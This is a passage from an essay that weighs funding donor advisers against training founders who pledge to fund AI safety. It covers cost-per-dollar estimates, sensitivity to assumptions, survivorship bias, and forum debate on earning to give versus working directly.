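The remaining inputs are the guesses from the Founding to Give case. Three-quarters of the founders keep their promise, a fifth of the money goes to AI safety, and it takes eight years to arrive. About 16 of the founders would otherwise have donated from a salary, which costs AI safety roughly $100,000:

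$$34 \times 0.1 \times \$5.5\text{M} \times 0.75 \times 0.2 \times 0.47 - \$0.10\text{M} \approx \$1.21\text{M}$$

The founders score higher, at $1.21 per dollar against $0.90. A funder who gave the $1 million directly to AI safety groups would score $1.00, so on these numbers neither effort is clearly worthwhile unless gifts to other causes also count. The ranking also depends heavily on the assumptions. Each row below changes only the assumptions listed in it.

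| Change | Advisers | Founders |
|---|---|---|
| None | $0.90 | $1.21 |
| Only 5% of companies raise venture capital | $0.90 | $0.56 |
| Founders would have given 30% anyway | $0.90 | $0.53 |
| Training costs twice as much | $0.90 | $0.61 |
| Founders give 1% to AI safety, as at Founders Pledge | $0.90 | $0.06 |
| Founders give half to AI safety | $0.90 | $3.03 |
| Discount rate of 20% | $0.69 | $0.56 |
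| Advisers cause 30% of the gifts | $1.35 | $1.21 |
| Advisers reach Longview's 2026 target of $23 per dollar | $1.73 | $1.21 |
| Advisers direct only $1 per dollar | $0.08 | $1.21 |

The share of founders' gifts that goes to AI safety matters most. Depending on that share, training founders can be more than three times as good as advice or nearly worthless. It is also the easiest input for a funder to change, by recruiting founders who already care about AI safety. The discount rate is a matter of judgement. On these inputs, advice is the better option at any rate above about 16%, so someone who expects dangerous AI within a few years should prefer it.

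The last row has a precedent, though it may look very pessimistic. In 2019, four years after its launch, Founders Pledge directed about as much to the charities it recommends as it spent on running itself. By 2024 it directed $16 for every dollar it spent, according to its chief executive, Goldberg, and in 2025 it directed $16.90. Four new advisers at an established organisation could use its reputation and contacts, but if they started from nothing, they could easily spend the whole million before anyone trusted them.

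Even at an established organisation, spending an extra million on fundraising might not bring in the average return. Coefficient Giving reports that its global health fundraising grants returned about five to six dollars per dollar in 2025, after adjustments. A commenter on its post pointed out that a high average can include wasted spending. If the first 80% of a budget returns $10 per dollar, the next 10% returns nothing and the last 10% loses a dollar for each one spent, the average is still $7.90.

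Another commenter replied that growth can also improve returns. In her example, a group with £200,000 spends £10,000 on a basic website and the rest on adverts that raise £4 per pound, so it raises £760,000. With £500,000, it can afford a £100,000 website and spends the rest on adverts that now raise £6 per pound, so it raises £2.4 million. The extra £300,000 raises about £5.50 per pound, compared with the old average of £3.80. Donor advisers' returns could fall or rise as they grow. Giving What We Can's history looks more like falling returns, and Founders Pledge's more like rising ones.

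The two efforts also differ in how often they fail completely. With 34 companies, there is only a 6% chance that any founding team makes more than $100 million in 2006 dollars, and that outcome accounts for over half of the expected extra donations. There is roughly a 64% chance that no team makes even $10 million. Advisers can fail too, but unlike a bankrupt company, a donor who turns down AI safety one year can still fund it the next.

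### The people missing from the record

These inputs all come from cases that someone thought worth recording, and a single case can determine how successful an approach looks. Without Coefficient, the AI safety funding that Manifund listed for 2025 falls from $566 million to $157 million. Without Anthropic, creating earners has produced FTX's awards, FTX's fraud and many modest donations. Opinions of this approach would also have changed much more than the advice people were acting on. An observer would have judged creating earners a triumph in late 2021, a disaster a year later and, in late 2026, possibly the best investment the movement ever made.

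Failed approaches to billionaires are especially hard to count because an adviser has good reasons to keep them private. She may want to try again, and the billionaire wouldn't want the publicity. The Giving Pledge gives only a very rough idea of how rare success is, since nobody knows how many of its signatories an adviser has ever spoken to about AI. It has nearly 260 signatories, according to Observer, and among those in these cases, only Moskovitz and Tuna became large and lasting funders of AI safety. One success among 20 signatories who had heard a serious pitch would mean a 5% chance, but among 200 it would mean 0.5%, and each approach would be worth a tenth as much.

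Tuna and Tallinn were also already curious, so persuading a retired property investor with an unexpected email is probably less likely to work than their cases suggest.

The start-up data also leaves out most founders, since it covers only companies that raised venture capital. FTX and Anthropic are famous because they became enormous. If they were the best results of 50 companies started by people close to effective altruism, the next founder has reason to be hopeful, but her chances are 40 times worse if there were 2,000.

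The survey of donors has a similar gap. Among people earning to give in 2020, those who had joined the movement between 2009 and 2014 gave a median of about $20,000, or 20% of their income. People may give more as their careers advance, or those who never gave much may have left the movement and stopped answering surveys. Both are probably true, but separating the two effects would require surveying the same people for years.

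### How each approach feeds the other

The cases overlap more than they appear to in the table. MacAskill persuaded Bankman-Fried before he had any money, Amodei joined Giving What We Can as a student, and AIM's programme probably did more to increase how much its founders promised to give than to make them founders. In each case, someone persuaded the future donor while they still cost little to reach. Even Giving What We Can, which mostly serves people on salaries, now has several pledgers who give over $1 million and say that it affects how much they give (Giving What We Can, *GWWC's 2025 impact evaluation*).

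People don't learn where to give by becoming rich, so the new earners then need advisers. If advisers moved one more percentage point of the $66 billion in Anthropic employees' pledges and matching shares to AI safety, the field would gain $660 million, more than it received in all of 2025. An adviser in December 2026 may therefore achieve more by advising a 30-year-old engineer than a 70-year-old billionaire, although many other charities have also noticed this opportunity.

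Persuaded donors also help create new wealth. Coefficient is a major funder of AIM, and it now buys shares in AI and biosecurity companies whose work it wants to support. By default, it and Good Ventures donate those shares to the Against Malaria Foundation, which funds mosquito nets, so that a financial stake can't bias their AI policy grants. The charity says Coefficient expects such investments to total hundreds of millions of dollars before the end of 2027.

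Persuading funders and creating earners affect each other's results, so it is risky to cut either one on the basis of its own returns. A programme for founders will seem less effective if nobody has persuaded good candidates to care about AI safety, and a donor adviser will seem more effective if someone else's work has just made 2,000 sympathetic people rich.

### Where people think the next effort should go

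Some effective altruists want Founders Pledge to recruit people who are already committed and help them found companies, which would reverse its current method. This could produce more large donors and make the movement less dependent on a few. One supporter trusted Founders Pledge to do this without steering people into shady industries, a serious worry so soon after FTX. A sceptic replied that ordinary incubators already help anyone who wants to start a company.

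Another objection is that people who start companies only to donate the money may run them badly, for example by cutting corners or selling too early. In 2006 Mark Zuckerberg turned down Yahoo's $1 billion offer for Facebook, which would have earned him about $250 million, because he liked running the company. A founder who only wanted to donate might well have accepted, and Moskovitz's fortune would then have been far smaller. In theory, a donor who cares equally about every dollar should also have refused the offer if she expected the company to keep growing. But refusing $250 million that could go to charity takes unusual confidence, and someone bored with her product is unlikely to have it.

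The proposal would also require Founders Pledge to do something it has no record of doing. AIM had years of experience matching founders but gave up, partly because it lacked the right business connections. Baas and T.K. suggest that whoever tries next should take account of Founders Pledge, which meets the same people at a later stage. A partnership might work better than a reversal, with a specialist incubator training the founders and Founders Pledge managing their pledges until they sell their companies.

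Coefficient is seeking money from existing fortunes as well as new ones. In October 2026 it appointed Joe Huston to lead and expand its advice to major donors, and its fundraising programme is interested in paying for more advisers to the very rich, particularly for global health. The argument for this is that one success can outweigh decades of salaries, but it is unclear whether successes like Tuna's can still happen. In 2011, hardly anyone was offering rich people rigorous advice about giving, whereas a billionaire in 2026 has probably heard of AI risk and may have decided against funding work on it. Older donors outside technology are therefore more attractive, since they may not have considered the question, but nobody has yet shown that enough of them will agree to give.

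A third group wants a mix, so that the field can survive any single failure. This is a good reason to have more donors, but the protection depends on who they are. Suppose 1,000 people each gave $20,000 a year to AI safety. Their $20 million would replace only 2% of the $1 billion that Coefficient plans for 2026. They could keep a few small critics of AI companies funded, but they couldn't make up for losing Coefficient. New technology billionaires could, but their fortunes might fall in the same crash as Moskovitz's. Protecting the field would require large donors whose wealth comes from other industries, such as shipping or retail, and advisers have found those people the hardest to reach.

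Small donors can still be useful because they can act quickly. *We need unhobbled donors* argues that the coming wealth will arrive slowly and unevenly, and that people who can give quickly should start projects that the largest funders will ignore. This supports earning to give for people who already have the money. It supports starting a company now less strongly, because much of the coming wealth would arrive before the founder's own money.

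Others think more people should do the work instead of raising money for it. In the EA Forum debate, Caleb wrote that nearly every funder he had talked to saw too few exciting projects, even though billions of dollars were already available. He added that most people earning to give weren't very ambitious about it, and that they learned less about the problems than people working on them. But he made an exception for anyone with even a very small chance of giving as much as Moskovitz.

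The shortage of grantmakers is part of the same argument. AI safety will need dozens more of them even if annual giving only doubles from its 2026 level, according to 80,000 Hours' *Grantmaking for AI safety*. *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers* (2026) adds that grantmakers can ease the shortage of founders by finding people to start new organisations. The blogger Scott Alexander asked why funders don't hire some of the many bright young people who want these jobs. He had been told that the work needs people with around six years' experience who already focus on AI safety. If so, a new graduate can't fill the gap next year, whether or not she chooses earning to give.

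Several people in the debate answered that jobs at effective charities attract plenty of outstanding applicants, so whoever takes one may add little beyond what the next candidate would have done. One of them, Vasco, put this into a simple ratio:

$$\frac{\text{impact of donating}}{\text{impact of the job}} = \frac{\text{extra share of earnings donated} \times \text{relative quality of the charity}}{\text{advantage over the next candidate}}$$

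In his example, someone donates an extra 10% of her earnings to a charity ten times as cost-effective as the one she could join, and the next candidate would be 10% worse at the job. Donating is then ten times as good as working there, mostly because of the difference between the charities. If she would instead donate to the charity that wants to hire her, the ratio falls to 1. If, in addition, the next candidate would be only half as good as her, as may be true for an experienced AI safety grantmaker, the ratio falls to 0.2, and she should take the job.

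Yonatan Cale, who has written about this choice on the forum, suggests that someone with a job offer ask the organisation whether it would rather have her or the amount she would donate from a better-paid job. Vasco worried that organisations would overstate the donation they would accept in her place, because she might give the money to someone else. She can partly solve this by promising in advance to donate it to the organisation that offered her the job.
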